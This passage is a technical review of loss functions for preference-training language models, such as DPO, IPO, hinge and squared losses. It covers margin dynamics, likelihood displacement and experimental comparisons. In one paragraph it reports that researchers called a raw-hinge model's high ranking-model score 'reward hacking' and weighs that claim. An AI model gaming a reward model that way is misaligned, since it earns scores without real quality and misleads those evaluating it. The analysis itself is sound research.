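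### The tail of the loss as a regulariser

The last row of the table covers unanimous preferences, where the losses differ most. The tail of each loss, its behaviour at large margins, determines how far the model can move from the reference model. Once the margin passes the target, as the pair weights showed, the logistic loss keeps increasing it, the hinge loss leaves it alone, and the squared loss reduces it.

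Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem from the paper that introduced IPO. The first of three possible responses always beats the second, and both always beat the third. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, gradient descent ends with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% under the hinge loss, and 56%, 29% and 15% under the squared loss. The squared loss ends closer to the reference because it penalizes the first response's margin over the third for exceeding 1. With the logistic loss, the first response's probability approaches 100% for any value of β.

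Near the starting point, regularisation comes from the curvature of the loss rather than its tails. For a smooth loss f, Tang and colleagues expand f(βh) around h = 0, where h = z/β is the unscaled lead. The first-order term raises the lead, and the second-order term penalises its square. The strength of the penalty relative to the first-order term is β|f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β/2 for the logistic loss and β for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the β of IPO for the same regularisation early in training. The hinge loss has no curvature at that point, so its regularisation comes entirely from the gradient becoming zero once the lead reaches the target. Comparing these losses at the same β therefore partly compares different amounts of regularisation.

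A preference loss that holds margins near a target restrains the model only on responses in the dataset. Reinforcement learning instead penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gradient of this penalty depends on responses the model currently produces. In a toy example with mixtures of bell curves, Tang and colleagues found settings where the squared penalty on dataset responses had a local minimum far from the reference distribution. A preference loss can therefore hold every training pair near its target while the model's behaviour drifts on other responses.

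### How margins grow over time

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out the path of the margin as well as its end point. In their model, a prompt has only two possible responses, whose probabilities add up to 1. Training follows the gradient of the full dataset in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow. For DPO, the lead then grows at the rate

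dh/dt = βσ(−βh),

where the time unit absorbs the learning rate. Starting from zero, the solution satisfies

exp(z) + z = 1 + β²t.

The margin z reaches 1 when β²t is about 2.7, 3 when it is about 22, and 5 when it is about 152. It never stops growing, but its growth becomes logarithmic. For IPO, the rate is proportional to the distance from the target lead h*, so the lead converges exponentially:

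h(t) = h* + (h(0) − h*) exp(−kt),

with a constant k that depends on the strength of the loss. Under the same assumptions, a hinge margin would rise in a straight line, reach 1 at β²t = 1 and stop.

Xu and colleagues then assume that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and average the effect of right and wrong labels on each pair. The DPO margin then stops growing at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.9 for 5% noise and 1.4 for 20%. They call the change from unbounded to bounded growth a phase transition. The logistic column of the table above shows the same effect, with a finite best margin whenever annotators disagree.

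The averaging step is a strong assumption. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, and a large model can memorise a wrong label for a particular pair. The data are then separable again, so the margins can keep growing, including in the wrong direction on mislabelled pairs.

The experiments support the contrast between the two losses more strongly than they support the formulas. In the main run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's stayed around its predicted value of 5. Six other models showed the same contrast. On three further datasets, however, IPO's margin ended at about 0, 1.1 and 8.5. DPO's margin is also hard to reconcile with the equation. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1,540 corresponds to z = 154, where the logistic weight is about 10⁻⁶⁷. A pair's own gradient could not have moved its margin that far, so most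 of the growth probably came from updates on other pairs.

The noise experiment has a similar problem. DPO's final margin fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% noise, while the formula with β = 0.1 predicts 29, 22 and 14. Xu and colleagues divide β by 4.4, a factor they fitted to the clean run, which gives 130, 97 and 61. This is a good match for a single fitted number. But they acknowledge that a change in training speed cannot move the point where a margin settles, so the factor has to include interactions between pairs. The factor fell to 1.9 on a larger dataset, and they have no way to predict it.

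These interactions matter for the argument about hard pairs. When pairs share parameters, the lead of pair j changes at a rate proportional to

Σᵢ σ(−zᵢ) ∇hⱼ · ∇hᵢ.

Once pair j has a large margin, it contributes very little to the update, so pairs with small or negative margins mainly determine how its margin changes. If their gradients point against pair j's, its margin shrinks. The hinge loss has this problem more severely, because a pair that has reached the target margin contributes nothing to the update until it falls back below the target.

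Xu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the rejected response's term in DPO by a factor γ, since their theory predicts that a higher γ concentrates the gradient on hard pairs sooner. On 50 hard examples, average accuracy was 91% at γ = 0.25, 97% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.75. Standard DPO, with γ = 1, ranged from 82% to 98% over three random seeds. Accuracy varied at least as much between these seeds as between values of γ, so the evidence that concentration caused the drop at higher γ is weak.

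### How β affects step size and stopping

Because training runs end, even a DPO margin stops growing at some point. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β affects this stopping point in two opposing ways. A larger β makes the loss saturate at a smaller lead, but it also makes the early steps larger, because the slope βσ(−βh) from the previous section starts at β/2. In the paper's runs with plain gradient descent, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

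He assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when this slope falls to a small tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βh) = τ gives

h_stop = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ.

If β is at or below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and training barely changes the model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above 2τ, the final lead rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. The formula gives the following leads for τ = 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate.

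| β | Lead at which training stops |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.0028 | 464 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

In a sweep on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest β the model stayed close to where it began. This contradicts the usual treatment of β as the strength of the tie to the reference model, which implies that a smaller β always lets the model move further. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't test where the peak should be.

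The dead zone is probably rare in practice. AdamW, the optimiser in most language-model training, rescales gradients, which offsets much of the effect unless β is very small. A typical value such as 0.1 is far larger than the β at which this sweep peaks. The hinge loss would have no peak, because under the same stopping rule a pair reaches its target of h = 1/β for any β above τ, given enough steps.

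Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β. This leaves the best solution unchanged and removes β's direct effect on step size, so β controls only how quickly a pair's weight fades.

### How a chosen response loses probability

The analysis so far tracks the difference between two log-probabilities, so it doesn't explain likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls while its lead over the rejected response grows. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "gradient entanglement".

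Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One small DPO step moves the parameters by C(g_c − g_r), where C is the product of the learning rate, β and the pair weight. To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

change in log π(y_c) ≈ C(‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r)

change in log π(y_r) ≈ C(g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²).

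The change in the lead is the first line minus the second, C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. The chosen response still loses probability if

g_c · g_r > ‖g_c‖².

The rejected response gains probability if g_c · g_r > ‖g_r‖². Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. In units of C, the chosen log-probability then changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4. The lead grows by 1.8 while both responses become less likely. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more likely.

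Because a cosine is at most 1, the chosen response can lose probability in this way only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often longer.

The pair weight is part of C, so it scales both changes without affecting their signs. Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss therefore doesn't prevent displacement, but it limits how long a pair can cause it, because a pair has zero weight once it reaches the required margin. IPO reverses both changes once a pair's margin passes the target.

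Adding an imitation term on the chosen response does change the condition. In the example above, a term of relative strength λ changes the chosen log-probability by (1 + λ) − 1.6, so the chosen response becomes more likely once λ exceeds 0.6. The term also pushes up the rejected log-probability, because the two gradients point in similar directions, and above λ = 1.5 the rejected response becomes more likely too. That would be undesirable in safety training, where the aim is often to make a harmful response less likely.

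### Two nearly identical responses

The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses are most alike when the responses themselves are similar. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one has "negative" instead of "positive". The gradients for their shared opening words cancel. At the word that differs, the update raises the probability of "positive" and lowers that of "negative", as intended.

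The problem comes from the words that the two responses share after the one that differs. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 after "positive" and 0.4 after "negative". The update pushes the word's log-probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is one minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.4 and the downward push is 0.6. If the same parameters control the word in both contexts, the net effect is downward, and the word becomes less likely in the chosen response.

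With only one alternative word at that position, the log-probability of the shared word falls by 0.16 in units of the step size. If "positive" and "negative" were equally likely and had no competitors, the log-probability gain at the differing word would be 1, so seven shared words would outweigh it. If the shared word's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the loss per word would be 0.02, and more than 50 shared words would be needed to outweigh the same gain. Displacement therefore depends on the length of the shared ending and on how much the earlier difference affects the model's confidence in it.

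Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with pairs of responses, one naming a tweet's sentiment correctly and the other incorrectly. The chosen response gained probability when the responses were one word long. It lost probability when both responses ended in the same word or phrase, and lost more with the longer ending. The gradients of the two responses were also more similar when the shared ending was longer. For individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost the same.

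The experiments supported the threshold less well than the explanation. In the runs with shared endings, the inner product never exceeded ‖g_c‖², so the chosen response's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition covers one pair at a time, while the same endings appeared in every pair in this dataset and their effects could add up.

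When models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on summaries of Reddit posts using DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and the rejected one fell further. Under four losses that explicitly support the chosen response's probability, including SLiC-HF, that probability rose, as the condition predicts.

Whether displacement is harmful depends on the data. If the preferred response is a correct proof or an answer from a stronger model, it should become more likely, or at least not less. If both responses are mediocre samples from the model itself, it may be better for both to lose probability to other responses, though the loss does not determine which ones.

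### Small differences and finite data

A pair can also be hard because its two responses are almost equally good. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why a reward model needs the most data to order such pairs correctly. If the error in an estimated score difference is smaller than the true difference, the estimate has the right sign. Let E be the mean squared error of the estimated differences on test pairs. Then for any threshold k,

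accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true difference of at least k) − E/k².

With E = 0.04, the subtracted term is 4 percentage points for k = 1 and 25 points for k = 0.4. At k = 0.2 it is 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. For common types of model, the bound on E shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training pairs. Halving k while keeping the same guarantee would then take about 16 times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, so real models may need less. It also compares datasets of different sizes, so it doesn't show that small differences are the last to be learned within one training run.

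Pukdee and colleagues supported the result with a synthetic test on 16 items. They trained a small network on comparisons generated from a known score, then on comparisons from a second score that ranked the items in the same order but had evenly spaced values. Even spacing made the smallest differences larger and gave higher accuracy. The gain was largest on pairs whose original differences were smallest, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

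Extra weight is a poor substitute for extra data, because multiplying the loss on a single label also multiplies its noise. When the true difference between two responses is 0.1, 52.5% of judgments favour the better one. Distinguishing this rate from a coin toss at the usual 95% level would take roughly 1,500 independent judgments of the pair, compared with about 14 for a difference of 1.

Choosing only difficult comparisons has a further drawback. In another test, Pukdee and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected responses. Accuracy was poor when nearly all of them were very bad or nearly all were very good. In both cases, the comparisons covered too few of the differences that the model had to judge later. Pukdee and colleagues call this coverage connectivity, and their bound on E grows as connectivity falls.

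### From margins to the quality of answers

The equations for margin growth cannot describe displacement because they assume only two possible responses, and a growing lead then always makes the chosen one more likely. A language model can shift probability to any other text, so Xu and colleagues exclude predictions of answer quality from their theory. The correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

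Their comparison of losses also provides little evidence that bounded margins are better in themselves. They added label smoothing to SimPO, treating every label as having a 5% chance of being wrong, so that its margin would have a finite end point. On IFEval, an automatic test of whether answers follow instructions, this raised the scores of three models from 66.5% to 66.8%, from 60.9% to 61.4%, and from 73.9% to 76.5%. But DPO with label smoothing scored about 1 point lower than plain DPO on average, and IPO, whose margins are also bounded, scored below DPO on all three models.

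The end point probably doesn't explain SimPO's gain either. SimPO scores responses per token, so the predicted lead of 29 would make the chosen response's tokens, on average, about 4 trillion times as likely as the rejected one's, and training is unlikely to get close to that.

Even the loss on held-out pairs can be a poor guide to a model's quality. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, because the DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the lead. But their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

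## Experiments comparing hinge and logistic losses on the same data

Kruzhilov's DPO runs showed that β and the learning rate can change a model's quality even when the validation loss barely moves. These settings also complicate comparisons of hinge and logistic losses, because the same values don't give the two losses equivalent training. A fair comparison would tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, measure the margin the same way for both, and include an imitation term with both or neither. To show anything about selective updates, it would also need to record how many pairs the hinge loss dropped. Most published experiments meet only some of these conditions.

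### SLiC-HF against imitation

Zhao and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they sampled eight summaries from the fine-tuned model. A ranking model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 64,000 human comparisons, compared the summaries in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches produced a preference pair. Training then used the raw hinge loss with a margin of 1, plus the imitation term.

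The ranking model preferred the SLiC-HF summaries to human-written references 86.21% of the time, compared with 44.96% for the starting model's summaries and 65.43% for those from a model fine-tuned further on the best of every eight samples. Since the ranking model also labelled the pairs and picked the best samples, these scores partly measure how well each method fits that model's preferences. However, human raters ranked the models in the same order. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the continued fine-tuning summary 5%. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at about 38 words against 28 for continued fine-tuning, but they still received higher ratings when the researchers grouped summaries by length.

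This is good evidence that a loss that also uses the rejected responses can beat imitation of the best ones, but the experiment had no logistic preference loss, so it is not evidence for the hinge shape. The other comparison was with a 6-billion-parameter model that an earlier team had trained with reinforcement learning. Raters preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of comparisons when the ranking model had labelled its pairs, and in 56% when an ordinary reward model had labelled them, which was not a significant lead. The loss was the same both times, so the source of the labels accounted for the difference.

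Zhao and colleagues also skipped the sampling step and trained directly on the human comparisons, in which other models had written the summaries. The hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries never stopped getting longer. The researchers used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint, which still had a win rate of 82.92%, with summaries averaging 41 words. They suspect the length kept growing because the other models' summaries were too unlike the model's own. The raw hinge may have contributed, because pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one tend to stay active longest. It can't be the whole explanation, since training with the same hinge did converge when the model's own samples were used.

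### Three losses and three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues compared DPO's logistic loss, the raw hinge and the reference-adjusted hinge, each on three sources of pairs. One source was human comparisons of other models' responses. Another was the model's own samples, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. For the third, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept eight, accepting a response with probability

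exp((r − r_max)/0.5),

where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. A response one point below the best one passes with a probability of 14%. This filtering approximates sampling from the best policy under the reward model, which is the distribution that the researchers argue preference pairs should come from.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which a large PaLM 2 model rated each model's output above the dataset's own target text. For the news articles, the researchers started from the Reddit summariser and used no news summaries or news preferences in training.

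| Task and loss | Human comparisons | Own samples | Filtered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, logistic | 67.72% | 69.02% | 71.86% |
| Reddit summaries, adjusted hinge | 66.63% | 68.46% | 70.84% |
| Reddit summaries, raw hinge | 60.54% | 67.34% | 69.26% |
| Dialogue, logistic | 24.01% | 39.56% | 40.98% |
| Dialogue, adjusted hinge | 22.89% | 35.96% | 38.58% |
| Dialogue, raw hinge | 15.69% | 30.66% | 32.56% |
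| News articles, logistic | 37.36% | 38.63% | 39.71% |
| News articles, adjusted hinge | 33.91% | 40.63% | 42.18% |
| News articles, raw hinge | 33.63% | 33.21% | 35.46% |

On dialogue, changing the source of the pairs raised the logistic result by 17 points. Switching to the model's own samples produced nearly all of that gain, and the filter added only 1.4 points. The switch changed both the writer of the responses and the labeller, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With a larger model and the logistic loss, filtered samples still beat human comparisons by 17 points on dialogue, but by only 1 point on Reddit summaries.

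Subtracting the reference gap made more difference than changing the shape of the loss. The adjusted hinge beat the raw hinge in all nine combinations, by 4.6 points on average. The logistic loss beat the adjusted hinge by only 1.0 point on average, and the difference between them never exceeded 3.6 points. On news articles, the adjusted hinge did better than the logistic loss with two of the three sources. A comparison of DPO with the original SLiC loss changes both the loss shape and the use of a reference model, so most of the difference could come from the reference model.

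On Reddit summaries with filtered samples, the raw hinge had the highest score from the ranking model, at 93.36%, compared with 92.80% for the adjusted hinge and 92.37% for the logistic loss. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the PaLM 2 judge ranked the losses in the opposite order. But a separate "gold" reward model, which they added as a check, also ranked the raw hinge first, at 84.40%. The gold model learned from the same human comparisons as the ranking model, so the two may share biases. Human ratings could have settled whether this was reward hacking, but the raters saw no output from the raw hinge.

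The raters did score the other two losses, on a scale from 1 to 5. With filtered samples, the logistic loss scored 4.02 on summaries and the adjusted hinge loss scored 3.97. On dialogue, the adjusted hinge loss scored higher, 3.60 to 3.37, contrary to the PaLM 2 judge's result. However, each rating task showed three responses from models trained with the same loss on different data, so the scores for the two losses come from separate tasks. The researchers drew no conclusion about which loss was better.

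The imitation term is a less likely source of bias, because none of the nine runs in the main comparison on each task used it. Liu and colleagues tested it separately with the raw hinge on Reddit summaries, at weights of 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500, and the judge's win rates stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. This is surprising, because at a weight of 500 one would expect imitation to dominate and the win rate to fall towards that of fine-tuning.

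Tuning is a weaker point of the design. All three losses used the same learning rate and the same β of 0.05 (γ in the paper), the best of three values tried on Reddit summaries. As a pair's lead grows from zero to the hinge target of 20 units of log-probability, the logistic weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.27. If few pairs went far beyond 20, the two losses produced similar updates and should have similar scores. Liu and colleagues did not report how many pairs passed the target.

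### Six losses, each with its own β

Tang and colleagues compared the logistic, hinge, squared, squared hinge, exponential and Savage losses on Reddit summaries, all with the reference adjustment and without an imitation term. To compare each loss at its best setting, they trained small T5 models with it over a wide range of β at two learning rates. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and every 2,000 steps they tested the model against a fixed strong model. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training pairs and judged the tests, so the training labels and the test results followed the same standard.

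As training moved the models away from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell. All six losses reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence, but at different values of β. The squared and squared hinge losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others did best at about 10. This fits the stronger regularisation that the squared losses apply at a given β. At large β, the squared losses also kept the models closer to the reference than the logistic loss did, and the hinge loss fell in between.

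The losses reach similar peaks even though they weight pairs very differently. The squared hinge gives the most weight to the worst-ranked pairs, while the Savage loss gives the most to pairs near a tie. If concentrating on badly misranked pairs were important for this task, the squared hinge should have visibly outperformed the Savage loss at their best settings. The peaks vary somewhat, with the exponential loss slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues caution that the variation may not be statistically significant.

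Consistent labels from one model could hide a difference that appears with noisy human labels. A second experiment used the original human labels, and a PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peaks were again similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, no loss had a clear lead. Setting β too high reduced performance more than changing the loss did.

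Given these results, a shared β could easily account for the logistic loss's 1-point average advantage in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, because the best β for one loss need not be the best for another. However, Tang and colleagues tested only small models on a single task, summarization, where outputs are short enough that differences in length matter less than they do in open-ended chat.

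### A hard gate against a soft gate

A hard cut-off did worse than a smooth one in a study by Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. Their Pairwise Cringe loss combines imitation of the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one. For each token of the rejected response, the penalty favours an alternative token that the model itself considers likely. A gate multiplies the whole loss by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the raw gap d between the two log-probabilities:

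soft gate = σ((b − d)/τ)

hard gate = 1 if d ≤ b, otherwise 0.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following, and averaged the results over three seeds. They then trained again from the same starting model, adding pairs built from the first-round model's responses and a reward model. A judge compared each model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

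| Loss | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cringe without a gate | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Hard gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Soft gate | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The soft gate beat the hard gate by more than 4 points in both rounds. The settings make it doubtful that it did so because it keeps easier pairs in training. In round 1, the hard gate used b = −10, which limited training to pairs where the rejected response was at least 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. The soft gate used b = −10 and τ = 10, which gave weights of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.02 to pairs with gaps of −30, 0 and 30. In round 2, the hard gate admitted every pair with a gap up to 10, while the soft gate, now with τ = 1, gave a pair with equal probabilities a weight of only 0.00005. The soft gate was more selective than the hard gate in that round, yet it won by 4.8 points.

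Xu and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the gate's gradient. As the gap grows, the soft gate's value falls and lowers the loss, so training widens the gap directly in addition to making the two Cringe updates. A hard gate is flat on both sides of its threshold and lacks this effect, whereas a hinge loss has a slope that directly widens the gap for every active pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence about keeping a gradient through the gate than about how hinge and logistic losses compare.

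The scale of the gap is also uncertain. The formula in the paper uses total log-probabilities, as the calculations above do, but the printed code averages them over tokens. With averages, a threshold of −10 would exclude practically every pair, and the hard-gate model could hardly have learned as much as it did. The researchers set the gate's parameters separately for each version, which makes a simple tuning error less likely, but they did not report how many pairs the hard gate admitted.

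### Small language models and protein models

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) compared DPO with a hinge version on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On the first version of AlpacaEval, the raw win rate was 34.60% for the hinge version and 34.41% for DPO. The length-controlled win rates were 16.37% and 15.02%. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one loss is better. The model's length-controlled win rate before any preference training was 16.39%, so the hinge version preserved that score and DPO may have lowered it slightly.

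The difference was larger with anchored preference optimization (APO), which scores the chosen and rejected responses separately against the reference model. Replacing its sigmoid functions with hinges raised the win rate from 34.02% to 36.02% and the length-controlled win rate from 15.68% to 17.07%. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to hard-example mining. They argue that the chosen response is longer in many easy pairs, so the hinge drops these pairs early and the model learns from pairs that differ in quality.

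Their own observations make this explanation unlikely. At β = 0.1, the value they used for the hinge version of APO, the log-ratios rarely passed the margin even late in training. Most examples therefore stayed active, so the loss could not have dropped many easy pairs. When they raised β to 1 or more, so many examples lost their gradient after a few steps that training stalled. The improvement at β = 0.1 may come from the different weights on active examples or from noise.

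The same study includes a loss with a hard cut-off. It subtracts a constant from the logistic loss and sets negative results to zero, so sufficiently easy pairs produce no update. Its win rate was 31.11%, below the untrained baseline's 32.92%. Yao and colleagues think a small model needs the easy pairs early in training. This is the reverse of their argument for the hinge, and they support neither claim with a measurement of active pairs. They used standard settings for the existing losses and did little tuning of the new ones.

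The clearest failure of a hinge loss in these experiments was with a protein model. In *Harnessing Preference Optimisation in Protein LMs for Hit Maturation in Cell Therapy*, Janocha, Ling and colleagues (2024) trained ProGen2, a language model of amino-acid sequences, to propose variants of a short region in receptors for immune cells. They had about 70,000 pairs, each combining a sequence that scored well in laboratory screening with one that scored poorly. They searched over learning rates and values of β for the logistic loss, the reference-adjusted hinge and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which evaluates chosen and rejected responses separately.

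The hinge models converged quickly and did well on held-out pairs, but they often generated trivial sequences. Janocha and colleagues suggest that the models' very small margins may explain this. However, a hinge loss is designed to stop widening margins at the target, so small margins alone don't indicate a fault. The choice of pairs may have contributed. The researchers set conservative thresholds to separate good from poor performers, so the model could probably order most pairs easily. The hinge loss also gives equal weight to all pairs below the target, which may also have contributed, given Rafailov and colleagues' warning about unweighted DPO.

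The paper does not report what share of outputs collapsed under each loss, so the result is qualitative. The logistic models had problems too, heavily lowering the probability of rejected sequences and becoming overconfident. Janocha and colleagues chose KTO for their laboratory tests, so there are no biological measurements of sequences from the hinge or logistic models. They also selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which can fail to detect a collapse in generation. They think the hinge loss might still be useful with harder pairs.

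### SLiC-HF and DPO with a newer judge

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO had a clear advantage over SLiC-HF. They generated new answers from models that the SimPO developers had released and used GPT-4.1 to judge them. The models had been trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many different models with ratings from a judge model.

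| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before preference training | 3.73% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, SLiC-HF | 5.20% | 14.4% | 4.99 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Mistral-7B, before preference training | 2.39% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral-7B, SLiC-HF | 4.42% | 6.0% | 4.43 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14% | 10.0% | 5.14 |

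DPO won on all three tests with both models. Mistral's 0.7-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is within sampling error for 805 instructions, but most of the other gaps point to a real difference in quality between these particular models. The new judge updates the comparison but not the models' training, so it adds no information about tuning.

The difference between SLiC and DPO can't be attributed to the shape of the logistic loss alone, because the two methods also differ in the reference adjustment and the imitation term. UltraFeedback consists of other models' responses, the kind of data on which Zhao and colleagues saw lengths grow without limit. On such data, Liu and colleagues found that the hinge loss without the reference adjustment trailed the logistic loss by 7 points on Reddit summaries and 8 points on dialogue, but with the adjustment it trailed by only about 1 point. A version of SLiC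 with the reference adjustment could plausibly have come much closer to DPO.

### How selective the hinge losses were

The experiments used very different hinge targets. Dividing each margin by β gives the target in units of log-probability, so the targets can be compared. The table leaves out the Cringe gates because they have no hinge.

| Experiment | Gap measured from | Hinge target | Tuning |
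|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Zero | 1 | One margin and learning rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Zero or reference | 20 | One β and learning rate for all losses |
| Tang and colleagues, model labels | Reference | About 0.1 at β = 10 | β swept for each loss, two learning rates |
| Tang and colleagues, human labels | Reference | 1 to 10 at the best β | β swept for each loss |
| Yao and colleagues, hinge version of APO | Reference | 10 for each response | Little tuning |
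| Janocha and colleagues | Reference | 10 at β = 0.1 | β and learning rate searched |

A pair meets a target of 0.1 once training has raised the odds of the chosen response by about 10%. A lead of 10 is about one unit per amino acid in the protein sequences, but only a small change per token in a long chat answer.

None of these papers reports the share of pairs with zero weight during training. Yao and colleagues list it as future work, along with a breakdown by response length to test their explanation of the length-controlled scores. Measuring the share would take almost no extra computation, because the training code already computes every pair's margin for the loss. It would also affect how to interpret a tie between losses. In the runs by Tang and colleagues with β near 10, the target was so close that many pairs probably passed it, so the similar peak suggests that dropping satisfied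 pairs did little harm. In the runs by Yao and colleagues with β = 0.1, nearly all examples stayed active, so even a reliable difference between the losses would have been little evidence about selective updates.

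## Experiments with margins set by the strength of a preference

The hinge losses compared so far use the same target margin for every pair in a dataset. But annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. One pair may contain a correct proof and a wrong one, while another contains two correct proofs, one slightly tidier. With strength ratings, a loss can require a large margin for the first pair and a small one for the second.

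The usual method turns the rating gap into a target margin m inside the logistic loss, so each pair has weight σ(m − z). The table shows the effect for the larger of two sets of target margins that Meta tested for Llama 2.

| Annotator's rating | Target m | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Better | 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
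| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Without targets, every pair would have the weights in the last row. With targets, a clear pair has about twice the weight of a doubtful one when the model scores both responses equally, and about ten times the weight at a lead of 3. The targets therefore give more weight to easy pairs, those with a large rating gap, but mainly among pairs the model already ranks correctly. When the model prefers the wrong response by 3 (z = −3), the weights range only from 0.95 to almost 1. With a hinge loss, max(0, m − z), a doubtful pair would stop contributing to the updates as soon as the model ranked it correctly, while a clear pair would contribute until its lead reached 3.

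This nearly reverses the support-vector argument, in which the pairs closest to the boundary matter most. The case for emphasizing clear pairs is that their labels are more reliable, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested.

### Llama 2

The best-known test of this loss is in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated their choice on the four levels in the table. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For the helpfulness model, the researchers compared a loss without a margin to losses with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0).

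| Targets | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs. Tripling the targets raised it by another 0.3 points on those pairs but lowered it by 0.7 points on the doubtful ones, so the average barely changed. A wider lead on a correctly ranked pair doesn't change accuracy, so any gain has to come from what the model learns from the clear pairs about other pairs.

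The average gain of about half a point is small compared with the likely sampling error. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches of annotations, so the helpfulness test had at most 14,000 pairs. The standard error of each average is therefore at least 0.4 points, though the error in the difference may be smaller because all three models were tested on the same pairs. The 1.6-point gain on the clearest pairs fits the design better, but neither comparison used repeated runs.

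Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the final chat model. If they are right, losing a little accuracy on doubtful pairs is a reasonable trade-off. However, the ablation tests only the reward model and doesn't compare chat models trained with and without the margin.

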